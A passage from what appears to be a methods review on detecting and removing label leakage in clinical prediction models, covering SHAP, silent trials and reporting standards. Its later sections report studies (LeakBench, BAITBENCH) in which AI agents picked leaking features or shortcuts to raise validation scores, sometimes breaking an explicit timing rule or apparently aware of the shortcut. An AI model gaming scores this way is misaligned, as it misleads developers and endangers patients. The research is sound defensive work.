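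These experiments measured trust, bias or decisions about cases. No participant had to find a field in a hospital table that staff had filled in too late, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about leak detection.

### Label leakage inside the explanation

An attribution method can leak the outcome even if the model and its data are sound. Jethani and colleagues found this problem in SHAP, LIME and other common methods that explain one class, such as "admitted" or "sent home". When such a method explains the class that turned out to be true, the features it ranks as important depend on the outcome.

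A patient has a 52% predicted chance of admission. The average is 30%, arrival by ambulance adds 20 percentage points, age adds 11, and normal vital signs subtract 9. If the hospital admitted the patient, the program explains "admitted" and lists the ambulance and age, which alone would bring the chance to 61%. If the hospital sent the patient home, the program explains "sent home" and lists normal vital signs first, which alone would bring it to 21%. A reader could guess the outcome from the list, even though the patient's data and the prediction are the same in both cases.

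Jethani and colleagues proved that features selected in this way can predict the true outcome better than all the features. They then tested common methods on heart tracings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries, and in all three datasets many of the methods produced short lists of features that appeared to outperform the full data. In one of their examples, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission, but leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" makes the chance look like 80%.

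Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one stops the outcome from leaking, but it can make the prediction look too certain. The patient above would still appear to have a 61% chance of admission. Jethani and colleagues recommend methods that account for every class: REAL-X and two of their own, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. SHAP-KL scores a set of features by how closely the prediction from that set matches the prediction from all the features. Normal vital signs then count as important because they lower the estimate from 61% to 52%.

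In the tests, the two new methods generally did not leak the outcome. When the older methods explained the predicted class, the recommended methods did better on average for the heart tracings and photographs, but slightly worse for the discharge summaries.

Most SHAP plots used to look for leaks avoid this problem because they explain the same class for every patient and show effects in both directions. Jethani and colleagues agree that a fixed class is useful for finding what raises or lowers the chance of one outcome. The risk is greater in case reviews that explain each patient's actual outcome and show only the top few features. Ordinary inputs could then seem to predict the outcome suspiciously well, and an auditor might mistake them for leaks.

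### Reviewers who can explain any ranking

A reviewer with clinical knowledge can often find a reason for whatever a plot shows. The corneal injury code in the mortality study, for example, had two opposite explanations that both sounded reasonable.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested how clinicians respond to wrong explanations. In 10 cases, they showed eight clinicians an AI's insulin dose with randomly shuffled attributions, without telling them about the shuffling. Experts had checked that the false explanations did not happen to make medical sense. The benefit of the AI's help, measured by a combined score for accuracy and confidence, shrank or became negative, especially among junior doctors. The test was small, but it suggests that clinicians don't simply disregard a bad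 explanation. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* also found that explanations influenced clinicians' views of which features matter, so an attribution plot may influence the judgement of the clinician reviewing it.

The main method used by He and colleagues also makes leaks harder to detect. They adjusted the insulin model's explanations to fit medical knowledge, without changing the model itself. This raised the overlap between the experts' most important features and the program's top ten from 58.6% to 80.6%. One adjustment reduced the credit given to missing records. If a model really relied on a blank field, as the New York admission model relied on "Unspecified" diagnoses, this adjustment would hide that reliance.

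Reviewers may not look at the explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to what the researchers had assumed. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician described opening an explanation only when the prediction conflicted with their own view. This habit is reasonable in practice but a poor way to find leaks. A leaking model agrees with the recorded outcome in almost every test case, so a reviewer who checks only disagreements would rarely open an explanation.

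One safeguard is to ask reviewers, before they see the ranking, when staff recorded each field. Another is to include a shuffled ranking among the real ones. If reviewers approve it just as readily, their approval of the real rankings is not evidence that the model is sound. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, similarly argues that researchers should evaluate plausibility, faithfulness to the model and users' understanding separately, and should document where the data came from.

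### The case for attribution as a cheap screen

Even with these limits, analysts can use attribution to decide which fields to check first. Explaining 10,000 visits takes about 13 minutes at the speed Lundberg and colleagues reported for a model with 1,000 trees.

Attribution has also found real faults. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a study of water quality monitoring, found that the columns that defined the label, along with modified copies of them, received 99.7% of the total SHAP importance. The model's accuracy had not revealed this. The researchers could have found the fault without SHAP by comparing the labelling rule with the list of inputs, but the plot gave them a reason to look.

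A clinical case is stronger evidence for the defenders. In *Supporting long-term condition management*, data scientists and clinicians reviewed SHAP plots for a model that predicted readmission within 90 days. The clinicians were surprised that the model gave a lower risk to patients with longer hospital stays in the past year. The data scientists then found they had started the 90-day period at admission instead of discharge. Patients still in hospital after 90 days could not be readmitted in that period, so the model had learned to associate long stays with low risk. Because the fault was in the definition of the outcome, checking when staff stored each input might not have found it.

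*The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports that some legal experts found SHAP plots uninformative or potentially misleading. But it also records the view that, with the plots, customers who want to contest a decision would "know where to further inquire".

The screen is more useful when a model has many fields. The Mayo Clinic models had 23 inputs, so a developer can check the storage time of every one without a ranking. With thousands of columns, it makes sense to start with those that most influence the predictions. The developer should still check the low-ranked fields later, because correlated copies, small subgroups and combinations of weak fields can all keep a leak out of the top 20.

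## Confirming and removing a suspected leak

An attribution plot, an implausibly high AUROC or a clinician's doubt can make a developer suspect a field, but none of them shows when staff stored it. The developer can determine in six steps whether the field leaks. The early steps take little effort and don't require a new model.

| Step | What it catches that other steps can miss | What it leaves open |
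|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the prediction time | Fields that are valid at 13:00 but not at 10:10 | Whether staff had stored a given field by then |
| 2. Trace each flagged field to its source and storage time | Late entries that make clinical sense | What the entry meant to the person who made it |
| 3. Ask the staff who enter it | Placeholders, workarounds, changes of policy, the meaning of a blank | How much the model relies on the field |
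| 4. Retrain without it | The size of the effect on the test score; hidden copies of the field | Whether the field is a leak or a good predictor |
| 5. Test on records as they stood at the prediction time | Overwritten values and defaults | Faults in the live data feed |
| 6. Run the model silently on live data | Missing inputs, faulty connections, the wrong patients | Which of several causes lowered the score |

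Suppose a developer in Western Australia builds a model that predicts, at the end of triage, whether a patient will be admitted, and SHAP ranks the stream field near the top. The value "Fast Track" pushes predictions strongly towards discharge home. The state's data dictionary doesn't give a time of entry for this field, so "Fast Track" could be a nurse's judgement at triage or a label that a doctor adds an hour later.

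### Tracing the field and asking about it

Ramadan and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, advise developers to define the prediction time in advance. Developers who choose it after seeing the results may be tempted to pick a later time to keep a strong feature. It also helps to tie the prediction time to an event that software can detect, such as the nurse saving the triage form, because "at triage" could mean any moment in a ten-minute assessment. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) did this in *DEPLOYR*, a system for running models inside Stanford's hospital records. Their models ran whenever a clinician signed an order for certain blood tests.

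The chosen event also determines which patients get a prediction, and so which visits belong in the data. For the stream model, the data include visits by patients who walk out after triage but not by those who leave before it.

The next step is to find the screen, form or program that produces each flagged field and when the system stored the value. Many hospital records have several times for one entry, such as when a nurse measured a pulse and when the nurse typed it in. Ramadan and colleagues warn that many apparent timestamps are poor guides to when information was known, because documentation lags behind care. They suggest drawing timelines for individual patients by storage time to show what data a live model would have had. Software can do part of the tracing if every column has a declared source.

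Suppose the system's change log for the stream field covers 1,000 visits, and that the final value was "Fast Track" in 200 of them. Staff had entered that value by the end of triage for 120 of those visits and later for the other 80. The field is therefore neither clearly valid nor clearly a leak, and the log doesn't record why the timing differed.

The people who enter the data can often explain a suspect field. The developer should ask who fills it in, what prompts them, what a blank means and whether anyone changes the value later. In this example, staff might say that doctors add "Fast Track" once they expect to send a patient home. The 80 late entries would then record a decision about the outcome, which no timestamp would show. Similarly, a documentation policy explained why the "Unspecified" diagnosis predicted admission in New York.

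Staff accounts have limits too, so they are worth comparing with the log. A triage nurse may describe only how the department is supposed to use a field, or how the day shift uses it. Ramadan and colleagues recommend involving information technologists and informaticians as well as clinicians, since a clinician may know what an entry means but not which of its timestamps the database keeps.

### Retraining, and testing on unfinished records

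The developer can retrain the model without the suspected field and compare the two versions on the same test visits. Removing the field along with any others that describe the same event is safer, because a remaining copy can keep the leak in the model. If the score hardly changes, either the field mattered little or another field has taken its place, and a new SHAP plot of the retrained model may show which one.

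A lower score after removing a field doesn't confirm a leak, because removing a legitimate input, such as the triage category in an admission model, would also lower the AUROC. Retraining without the field measures how much the score depends on it. Whether the model may use the field depends on when its value was stored and on the staff's explanation.

Deleting the stream field would also discard the 120 entries that nurses made in time. It is better to rebuild the column so that it contains "Fast Track" only if staff had stored it by the end of triage. This requires a snapshot, a copy of the record as it stood at the prediction time. If the hospital keeps a full change log, the developer can reconstruct a snapshot of each past visit by taking the last value stored before the prediction time, or a blank if there was none.

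Snapshots also show what the original model would have done in live use. Suppose the hospital admitted 300 of the 1,000 patients, including four of the 200 with "Fast Track" in the finished record. For simplicity, assume the model uses only this field.

| Model | Data used for testing | Risk with "Fast Track" | Risk without it | Expected admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Finished records | 4/200 = 2% | 296/800 = 37% | 200 × 0.02 + 800 × 0.37 = 300 |
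| Original | Snapshots | 2% | 37% | 120 × 0.02 + 880 × 0.37 = 328 |
| Rebuilt | Snapshots | 3/120 = 2.5% | 297/880 = 33.75% | 120 × 0.025 + 880 × 0.3375 = 300 |

On finished records, the original model's predicted total of admissions matches the actual total. On snapshots, its prediction is 28 too high, because the model scores the 80 patients who don't yet have the label as if they would never get it. Retraining without the field would not have revealed this error.

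Many hospitals can't reconstruct snapshots. Western Australia's state collection, for example, overwrites its load time whenever a record changes. A developer there would have to start saving a copy of each live record at the prediction time and wait until there are enough visits to test on. A few weeks may be enough to test a model that predicts admission, which is common, but not one that predicts death in the department.

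### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its predictions. Snapshots can't fully replace a silent trial, because they usually come from a research database, and the live model has to get its inputs from a different system.

Corbin and colleagues ran silent trials of 12 models at Stanford. Each model predicts whether one blood test result, such as sodium, will be abnormal. They trained the models on orders from 2015 to 2021 in a research database that was several processing steps removed from the live records. From 11 January to 15 February 2023, each relevant order triggered a program that collected the patient's data from the live system and stored the prediction with its inputs. Another program later looked up the actual result.

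All 12 models had a lower AUROC in the silent trial than in the earlier test. The drop averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium (0.79 to 0.71). The calcium drop is well within the margin of error, but the sodium drop is not.

Corbin and colleagues give three possible reasons. Patients and practice may have changed since 2021, some data in the research database may not have been available live, and the translation between the two systems may have been imperfect. Only the second is leakage, and the trial doesn't separate its effect from those of the other two. The patients did differ; those with magnesium orders, for instance, were on average nine years older in the silent trial.

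A hospital could use the stored inputs to separate the causes. Some months after the trial, the developer would extract the same visits from the research database and rerun the same model on them. The patients and outcomes are identical, so any difference in score must come from the inputs. Comparing the two versions column by column would then show where they disagree. For the stream field, the stored inputs would contain 120 "Fast Track" patients and the later extract 200. A faulty translation could also cause a mismatch, but it would usually affect entries regardless of when staff made them.

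Silent trials can also expose mistakes in patient selection. Corbin and colleagues mention exclusion criteria that can be observed only after the prediction. An admission model trained without patients who did not wait has this fault. In a silent trial, it has to make predictions for those patients too, so its overprediction of admissions should become visible.

The silent trial must run before anyone acts on the predictions, because a response can change the outcome, as with the surge team at Children's National. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to deploy a model on its silent-trial performance. This seems sensible, though a drop of 0.05 should also prompt a search for the cause, because a leaking field and an ageing dataset need different fixes.

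### Why a correlation screen is not enough

A quicker method would be to discard the columns most strongly correlated with the outcome. Momahhed and Haghighathoseini (2026), in *Machine learning–optimized discharge timing in typhoid care*, included such a screen in what they call a strict anti-leakage protocol. They used insurance claims for 13,105 typhoid episodes in Iran to predict which patients would stay too long. They removed variables that directly encode length of stay, such as cost per day, and all financial components whose correlation with length of stay was 0.40 or more.

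The "leakage-free" inputs still include discharge status, which records whether the patient recovered, went to another hospital or died. This is not known at admission, and the protocol's stated purpose was to keep only predictors that are.

A correlation coefficient can't detect this kind of problem reliably because it measures association across all patients, and a leak may concern only a few. In the earlier example of 1,000 emergency visits, the hospital admitted 300 patients, and none of the 70 with a "did not wait" label. The label therefore rules out admission with certainty, yet its correlation with admission is weak:

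*r* = (0 − 0.07 × 0.30) / √(0.07 × 0.93 × 0.30 × 0.70) = −0.18

A screen at 0.40 would keep this label and could discard a legitimate measure of severity that predicts the outcome well. The developer needs to separate early entries from late ones, which a threshold on predictive strength does not do.

The retained field probably did little harm in the typhoid study. The model had an AUROC of 0.862, and the discharge status variables had average SHAP values between 0 and 0.047, compared with 1.056 for the top input. That input, a yes-or-no flag for bills under Iran's preferential foreign currency scheme, deserves more attention. Momahhed and Haghighathoseini interpret it as a sign of the patient's payer category, such as non-citizen resident.

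If the hospital knows that category at registration, the flag is a valid input. But the researchers derived it from an amount requested on the claim, and they treat a missing amount as a sign that certain billing conditions did not arise. If those conditions depend on the care a patient received, a longer stay would give them more chances to arise, and the flag would be a leak. Tracing the flag to the form or program that sets it would show whether it is one.

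The outcome definition makes the check more important. The methods define a long stay as three days or more, but the results use one day or more. The 5,784 "prolonged" stays are therefore all the patients who stayed at least one day, and the other 7,321 patients went home the day they arrived. The model may have learned mainly to tell admitted patients from same-day visitors, a distinction that a billing flag could easily reveal. When the researchers predicted which of the admitted patients stayed more than one day, the AUROC was 0.59.

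### Masking discharge words in surgical notes

A leak is harder to remove from free text than from a column, because one note can contain both a blood pressure and a sentence about going home. The Californian team that used SHAP to find discharge words in spine surgery notes tried to remove those words before retraining. It described the method in two papers, published in February and November 2026.

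*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, February 2026) gives the cohort as 1,251 patients, but that is the size of the training set. Adding the 313 validation patients and 392 test patients brings the total to 1,956, the same as in the November paper. The outcome in both papers is discharge on the day after surgery.

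The researchers first trained a language model on unmasked notes and calculated SHAP values for the words in the training set. They then selected the words that were both among the most influential (the top 1% in the February paper) and on a list of discharge-related terms they had drawn up beforehand, such as "discharge", "dc" and "tomorrow". They replaced these words with a mask symbol and trained again.

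The second condition limited SHAP to words the researchers had already thought of. A phrase such as "daughter collecting her at nine" would stay in the notes however influential it was. This makes the method more cautious than masking everything with a high SHAP value, which would also remove clinical terms, but the method can't find an unexpected leak by itself.

In the November paper, the researchers retrained the language model on masked notes and tested it on unmasked ones. In February, they combined the notes with structured data, such as laboratory results and procedure codes, in four simpler models. In the table, recall is the share of next-day discharges that a model identified. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient went home the next day, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

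| Model | AUROC, before → after masking | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, notes only (November) | 0.88 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.093 → 0.071 |
| LightGBM, notes and structured data (February) | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.82 → 0 | 0.09 → 0.02 |
| XGBoost (February) | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.78 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.02 |
| Random forest (February) | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.67 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.03 |
| Logistic regression (February) | 0.78 → 0.93 | 0.71 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.02 |

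After masking, three of the four February models predicted that nobody would go home the next day. Cho and colleagues describe this as a shift towards conservative predictions, with better calibration but no practical use at the standard 50% cut-off.

However, the February figures before and after masking don't seem to come from the same data. After masking, the three models predicted "stays" for every patient and were right 96% of the time, so about 4% of the patients in that test went home the next day. Before masking, 70 of 313 patients (22%) did.

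The logistic regression results also suggest that the data differed. The model's AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.93, although masking only removed information. Its precision of 0.69 requires at least nine correct predictions (9 of 13). If those nine were 9% of all next-day discharges, there were about 95 or more such discharges. At a rate of roughly 4%, this implies more than 2,000 records, more than the whole cohort contains. Perhaps the researchers counted individual notes or used a different extract.

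A rarer outcome lowers the Brier score even if the model is no better. Predicting the average probability for every patient would give a score of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17 at a 22% outcome rate and 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.04 at a 4% rate. LightGBM's scores of 0.09 and 0.02 are each about half of these values, so its predictions did not clearly improve relative to this benchmark. The February comparison is therefore not good evidence that masking improves calibration.

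The rarer outcome could also explain much of the fall in recall. When only 4% of patients go home the next day, few patients will have a predicted probability above 50%. With an AUROC of 0.91, the model still ranked patients well, and Cho and colleagues note that a different cut-off could make it useful again. But rarity may not be the whole explanation, because another neural network in the same paper also predicted no next-day discharges, although 88 of the 392 patients in its test set had one.

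The November comparison is more convincing because both versions were tested on the same notes. Masking also raised precision, from 0.61 to 0.66. The outcome rate is uncertain here too. In the same table, LightGBM with structured data has a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.62 and a Brier score of 0.042. If 22% of patients went home the next day and the cut-off was 50%, about 15% of the predictions were wrong. Each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the Brier score would be at least 0.037 even if every other prediction were perfect. A score of 0.042 leaves almost no room for the uncertainty that correct predictions normally have, which suggests that the outcome was rarer than 22% in this test as well. The comparison between the two language models is still fair if they were tested on the same patients.

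Cho and colleagues concede that they did not try masking random words, so it remains unclear whether the choice of words mattered. A control would mask equally common words chosen at random and retrain the model in the same way. If this changed recall and the Brier score about as much as masking discharge language did, the effect would come from training on damaged text in general, which can make a model less confident, and not from removing those particular words.

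They also point out that the mask symbol can become a clue. If it replaces "tomorrow" mostly in the notes of patients who went home early, the model can learn to associate the symbol with discharge. The surrounding words can also reveal what was masked. In their example, masking "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" still leaves "Likely home".

Masking also doesn't fix the problem with note timing. Both papers choose which notes to include according to when the patient went home, so the selection may reveal the outcome. A cleaner design would set one prediction time for all patients, such as 20:00 on the day of surgery, and use every note stored by then. Masking would then make sense only if the hospital wanted a prediction independent of the surgeon's plan, which is a different aim from removing leakage.

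### What reporting standards ask about timing

A reader can check for leakage only if the published study explains when its inputs became available. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a widely recognised standard, covers this in part. It lists 27 items that prediction studies should report. One is a definition of all predictors, "including how and when they were measured". Another is how users should handle inputs that are unavailable when they implement the model.

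The time of measurement is different from the time of storage, and it isn't obvious what "measured" would mean for a diagnosis code. The item on unavailable inputs is more likely to expose a leak, because anyone answering it for a disposition field will find that the field is never available in time.

Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. Authors who report using the disposition recorded at departure have described their predictor properly, even though the model can't work at triage. Momahhed and Haghighathoseini say they followed TRIPOD guidance, and their methods section lists discharge status, which allows readers to find the problem. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) presents an updated scoring system for how completely studies report their methods, but a complete report can still describe a leaking model.

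*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets include questions on whether the predictors were "available at the time the model was intended to be used", which is close to the availability rule, and whether staff assessed them without knowing the outcome. Final ICD codes fail both checks. Another question, on whether the inclusions and exclusions produced a representative dataset, applies to studies that drop patients who did not wait.

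The tool's definition of "data leakage" could mislead a reviewer, though. Moons and colleagues use the term only for data from model development getting into the evaluation, such as when the same patient appears in both. The question that uses the term is about how the data were split, so a reviewer could correctly answer that the researchers avoided data leakage even if a disposition field was among the predictors. The reviewer should catch that field when answering the question about availability, but only if they know when staff recorded it.

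Ramadan and colleagues propose adding a short "variable availability statement" that would supply this information. Authors would name the source of each class of variable, state their assumptions about when it becomes available, and explain how those assumptions fit the model's intended use. For the stream model, which runs when the nurse saves the triage form, the statement could contain the following.

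| Variables | Source | When stored | Use in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, mode of arrival | Registration screen | Usually on arrival | Values stored by the prediction time |
| Triage category, first vital signs | Triage form | When the nurse saves the form | Original values; later changes ignored |
| Stream | Optional field, completed by ED staff | At triage or later | "Fast Track" only if stored by the prediction time |
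| Diagnoses from earlier stays | Hospital coding system | After coders finish each stay | Only codes that were final before arrival |
| Disposition, ED diagnosis, billing class | Discharge screen and billing software | End of the visit or later | Excluded |

A statement like this is short, and writing it forces the developer to carry out at least the first two steps of the check. Readers usually can't inspect the hospital's change log, so they have to trust the authors to be accurate. But writing the statement would make some leaks hard to overlook. For example, researchers who used MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes to predict death in the same admission would have to write that staff assigned those codes after the patient had left the hospital or died.

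## Automated model builders that select leaking fields

The checks in the previous section rely on a developer becoming suspicious of a field, but software can also choose the fields. A program that keeps whatever raises the validation score (the score on records set aside for comparing models) can keep a leaking field, because the validation records are also finished and the leak raises the score on them too.

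### Forward selection

Forward selection is one of the simplest ways to choose features, and it involves no language model. The program tries each feature alone and keeps the one with the best validation score. It then tries adding each of the others, keeps the best addition, and repeats this step until no addition improves the score.

Take the 1,000 visits from the SHAP example, where the candidates are age (75 or over) and "bed allocated". Age alone gives an AUROC of 0.72, the bed field alone gives 0.89, and the two together give 0.96. Forward selection therefore picks the bed field first and then adds age. At the end of triage, the bed field is blank for everyone, so the model can rank patients only by age and its AUROC falls to 0.72. It also treats every blank as a sign that the patient will go home:

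Expected admissions = 275 × 0.34 + 725 × 0.015 = 104

The true number is 300. The program worked as designed, since the bed field is the best predictor in finished records. Any search that judges features only by how well they predict in finished records has the same weakness. It leaves out a leaking field only if the field adds nothing to the features already chosen or the search stops too soon.

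Bao and colleagues tested this in LeakBench, which they described in an October 2026 preprint. Its synthetic task imitates inpatient records from several hospitals. The goal is to predict at admission whether a patient will die in hospital, as about 8% do. The researchers built in three leaks: procedures, length of stay and complications during the stay. Forward selection chose all three in each of 10 runs, whether it maximised AUROC or AUPRC. The first leak entered at step 2.8 on average with AUROC and 2.6 with AUPRC, so in at least some runs a legitimate feature was chosen first.

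Forward selection also chose leaks in real data, both in MIMIC-IV and in records of 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals. The labels for the Chinese data rely on present-on-admission flags, so they may miss some leaks.

### Agents with and without a timing rule

In this setting, an agent is a language model that can run code, examine the results and decide what to do next. Unlike forward selection, it can use the meaning of a field. Even if a patient's total length of stay raises the score, the agent might recognise that nobody knows it at admission.

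Bao and colleagues distinguished two ways an agent can come to select a leaking feature. In the first, the agent is told to maximize AUROC but is given no prediction time, so no rule excludes fields recorded later. In the second, the agent is told to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later, but it breaks that rule. The table shows how many runs on the synthetic task selected at least one leaking feature.

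| Model and month (2026) | No timing rule | Timing rule | Rule and warning of an audit | Feedback from a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not run | Not run |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not run | Not run |
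| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | Not run |

The September results suggest that one sentence about timing can be enough to prevent leakage, but 0 of 10 runs is compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%. The two newer models followed a rule that the older ones often broke. The interface and some settings also changed, so this doesn't prove that newer models are better at following rules.

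The results without a rule are harder to judge. If nobody states a prediction time, a complication recorded on the third day is a valid input for a model that runs on the fourth. Total length of stay can't be justified this way, because it is known only after the patient has died or gone home. A count of runs with any leak does not distinguish between these two choices.

Claude's runs show that a language model can exclude leaking features without being told to. Claude found that these features raised the AUROC, then excluded them because they would not be available at admission. However, each condition had only three runs, all through a chat interface. In four earlier runs without such an instruction, Claude used leaking features every time, but the task was a different version, so comparing the two sets can't show whether Claude improved.

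A further weakness of the August results is that Bao and colleagues have the counts but not the full logs, so nobody can check whether an agent misunderstood the rule or disregarded it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, shows how much logs can help. A language model looking for data leakage was right 45.5% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 80% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

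The September runs of DeepSeek and GPT-6 Astra have full logs, but the researchers changed the DeepSeek setup after a first batch in which nine of 20 runs ended without a readable answer. They raised the limit on the agent's steps from five to eight and used a second batch as their main result. In the first batch, all three readable runs without the rule leaked, and none of the eight with it did. It would have been better to fix the limit in advance, but in both batches, runs leaked less often with the rule.

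### Checking where a feature came from

LeakBench's check applies the availability rule regardless of the validation score. Someone has to label the source columns in advance. When an agent submits a model, the check looks up each selected feature and traces computed features back to their declared sources. The model fails if any selected feature has a label of 0. The program then refits the model without the flagged features to measure how much they raised the score.

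A filter that searches for forbidden field names is simpler than the provenance check but much weaker. With the original names, it caught the leaks in all 10 forward-selection runs. After the researchers relabelled the columns, it caught none, while the provenance check still caught all 10. Relabelling did not change which columns forward selection chose, because the method uses only their values.

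A name filter can fail on ordinary hospital data even when no fields have been relabelled. "Stream" sounds like a triage entry, but staff may complete it later. A filter that blocks the word "admission" would also discard "admissions in the past year", which is usually valid. Clear names are still worth keeping because they may help an agent recognise a field that is completed late. In a small test with a local language model, three of five readable runs leaked under the original names, compared with all five readable runs after relabelling.

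The provenance check made no errors on 90 test submissions. But the researchers wrote both the labels and the tests, so the result shows only that the program applies its labels correctly. No independent experts have yet confirmed the labels or the rules, though a study with clinicians and methodologists is under way.

Even a low rate of labelling errors could matter a great deal. If an extract has 40 late fields and each has an independent 2% chance of a wrong label, the chance that at least one passes as valid is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or 55%. An agent that searches for the highest score is quite likely to find such a field.

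The check also relies on the declared list of sources being true, unless the system works out the sources from the code that the agent ran. It does not test whether the outcome is defined correctly, so it would have missed the readmission model whose 90-day period started at admission instead of discharge.

Labels for whole columns can also miss leaks that depend on which rows a feature uses. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), a study outside medicine, a coding agent created two features from the past week's outcomes. When a prediction was made midweek, these features could include outcomes from later that week. The researchers found the problem by reading the agent's log and asking it to check its own work, and they excluded both features from the reported results. An emergency department's "average wait this week" could leak in the same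 way, even if the waiting-time column is valid for earlier patients. Detecting the leak would require checking the date of every row in the average.

A hospital without availability labels can search for statistical signs of leakage instead. *bioLeak* (2026), an R package, does this, but its developers state that it can't prove there is no leakage. Its single-variable scan can miss indirect clues to the outcome, and its multivariable scan may flag ordinary predictive information as leakage. The correlation screen in the typhoid study had similar faults.

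Once the check has found a leak, removing it is easy. In a test with three runs per type of feedback, a local language model removed every leak after one round when the feedback stated only the general timing rule. Telling it to try again, or that it had failed, never worked. A short program that deletes the flagged features and refits the prediction model also removed the leaks in all 10 runs, so this repair doesn't need a language model.

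### Other agents that build clinical models

Agents can already build competitive clinical models. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 75 healthcare tasks, 11 of which required building a prediction model. To pass those 11, an agent had to match or beat reference models designed by people. Every agent passed at least seven, and GPT-6 Astra passed all 11.

Six of the 11 tasks used Stanford hospital records to predict new diagnoses, such as a heart attack. For the test patients, the researchers removed events that began at or after the prediction time and blanked any later end times. But they left the training and validation patients' timelines intact. An audit found that a visit starting before the prediction time could have an end time after it. It also found that code for the heart attack task was exposed to this problem.

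A model that relied on such an end time would probably score worse on the final test, where the value is blank, but the leak could still raise its validation score. A hospital could cut off its validation records at the prediction time too. In the example with 1,000 visits, the bed field would then be blank for every validation patient, so adding it during forward selection would not improve the validation score.

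*DoctorAgents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limited the data before its agents began. To predict death in intensive care, for instance, the agents had only the first 48 hours of data. The agents then revised their models repeatedly, guided by the validation score. Limiting the data first is probably the safest arrangement, provided that the cut-off uses the time each entry was stored.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to grade the agents' features for clinical and mathematical sense, based on their names, calculations and the task. Such a review could catch an absurd feature, but it can't establish when a hospital stored a value. *FeatEHR-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write features from a dataset description, without access to patient records. Adding each field's storage time to that description would give the model what it needs to apply the availability rule. The developers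 recommend expert review before clinical use because the generated code may contain faulty logic.

### Whether to call it reward hacking

Reward hacking usually means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Bao and colleagues use the term when a model builder selects leaking inputs because they raise the validation score, and say explicitly that they don't attribute intent. By this definition, even forward selection is reward hacking when it picks a leaking field, although it uses no information about what the fields mean.

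*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies agents that tamper with the scoring program or gain access to held-out test data during training. In LeakBench, by contrast, the agents may use every column and the scoring program works as intended, so the problem is what the score leaves out.

A broad definition of reward hacking can also include reasonable modelling. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted optional shortcuts in three artificial datasets and tested seven agents. Two language-model judges labelled 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, under a definition that includes ordinary optimisation of a flawed score. Most commonly, the agents predicted a result for a person or device from that person's or device's earlier results. This approach fails for new people or devices, but it might be sensible for a hospital that expects its patients to return.

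The strongest reason to use the term is that the agents often seemed to recognise the problem. For six of the seven agents, the logs of most runs judged to be hacking contained signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut. An explicit rule against leakage and similar shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, a much smaller effect than in LeakBench's September runs. The models and tasks differed, but the wording of the rule may also have mattered. LeakBench's rule specifies a point in time, so an agent can check each field against it, whereas a general warning leaves the agent to work out what counts as a shortcut.

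It seems more useful for a hospital to ask whether anyone stated the timing rule. If nobody did, the first remedy is to state it. If the rule was stated and an agent broke it, the hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. "Reward hacking" fits this second case better, though breaking the rule doesn't prove that the agent was pursuing a score.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse eye-treatment records using a written plan. The plan excluded the number of injections from the main statistical model and explained why. All eight completed runs that received the plan included the injection count anyway, although they had no score to maximise. The researchers suggest that language models reproduce what a plan includes more reliably than they omit what it excludes.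 The August agents that broke LeakBench's timing rule may have made the same kind of mistake, but this can't be confirmed without their logs.
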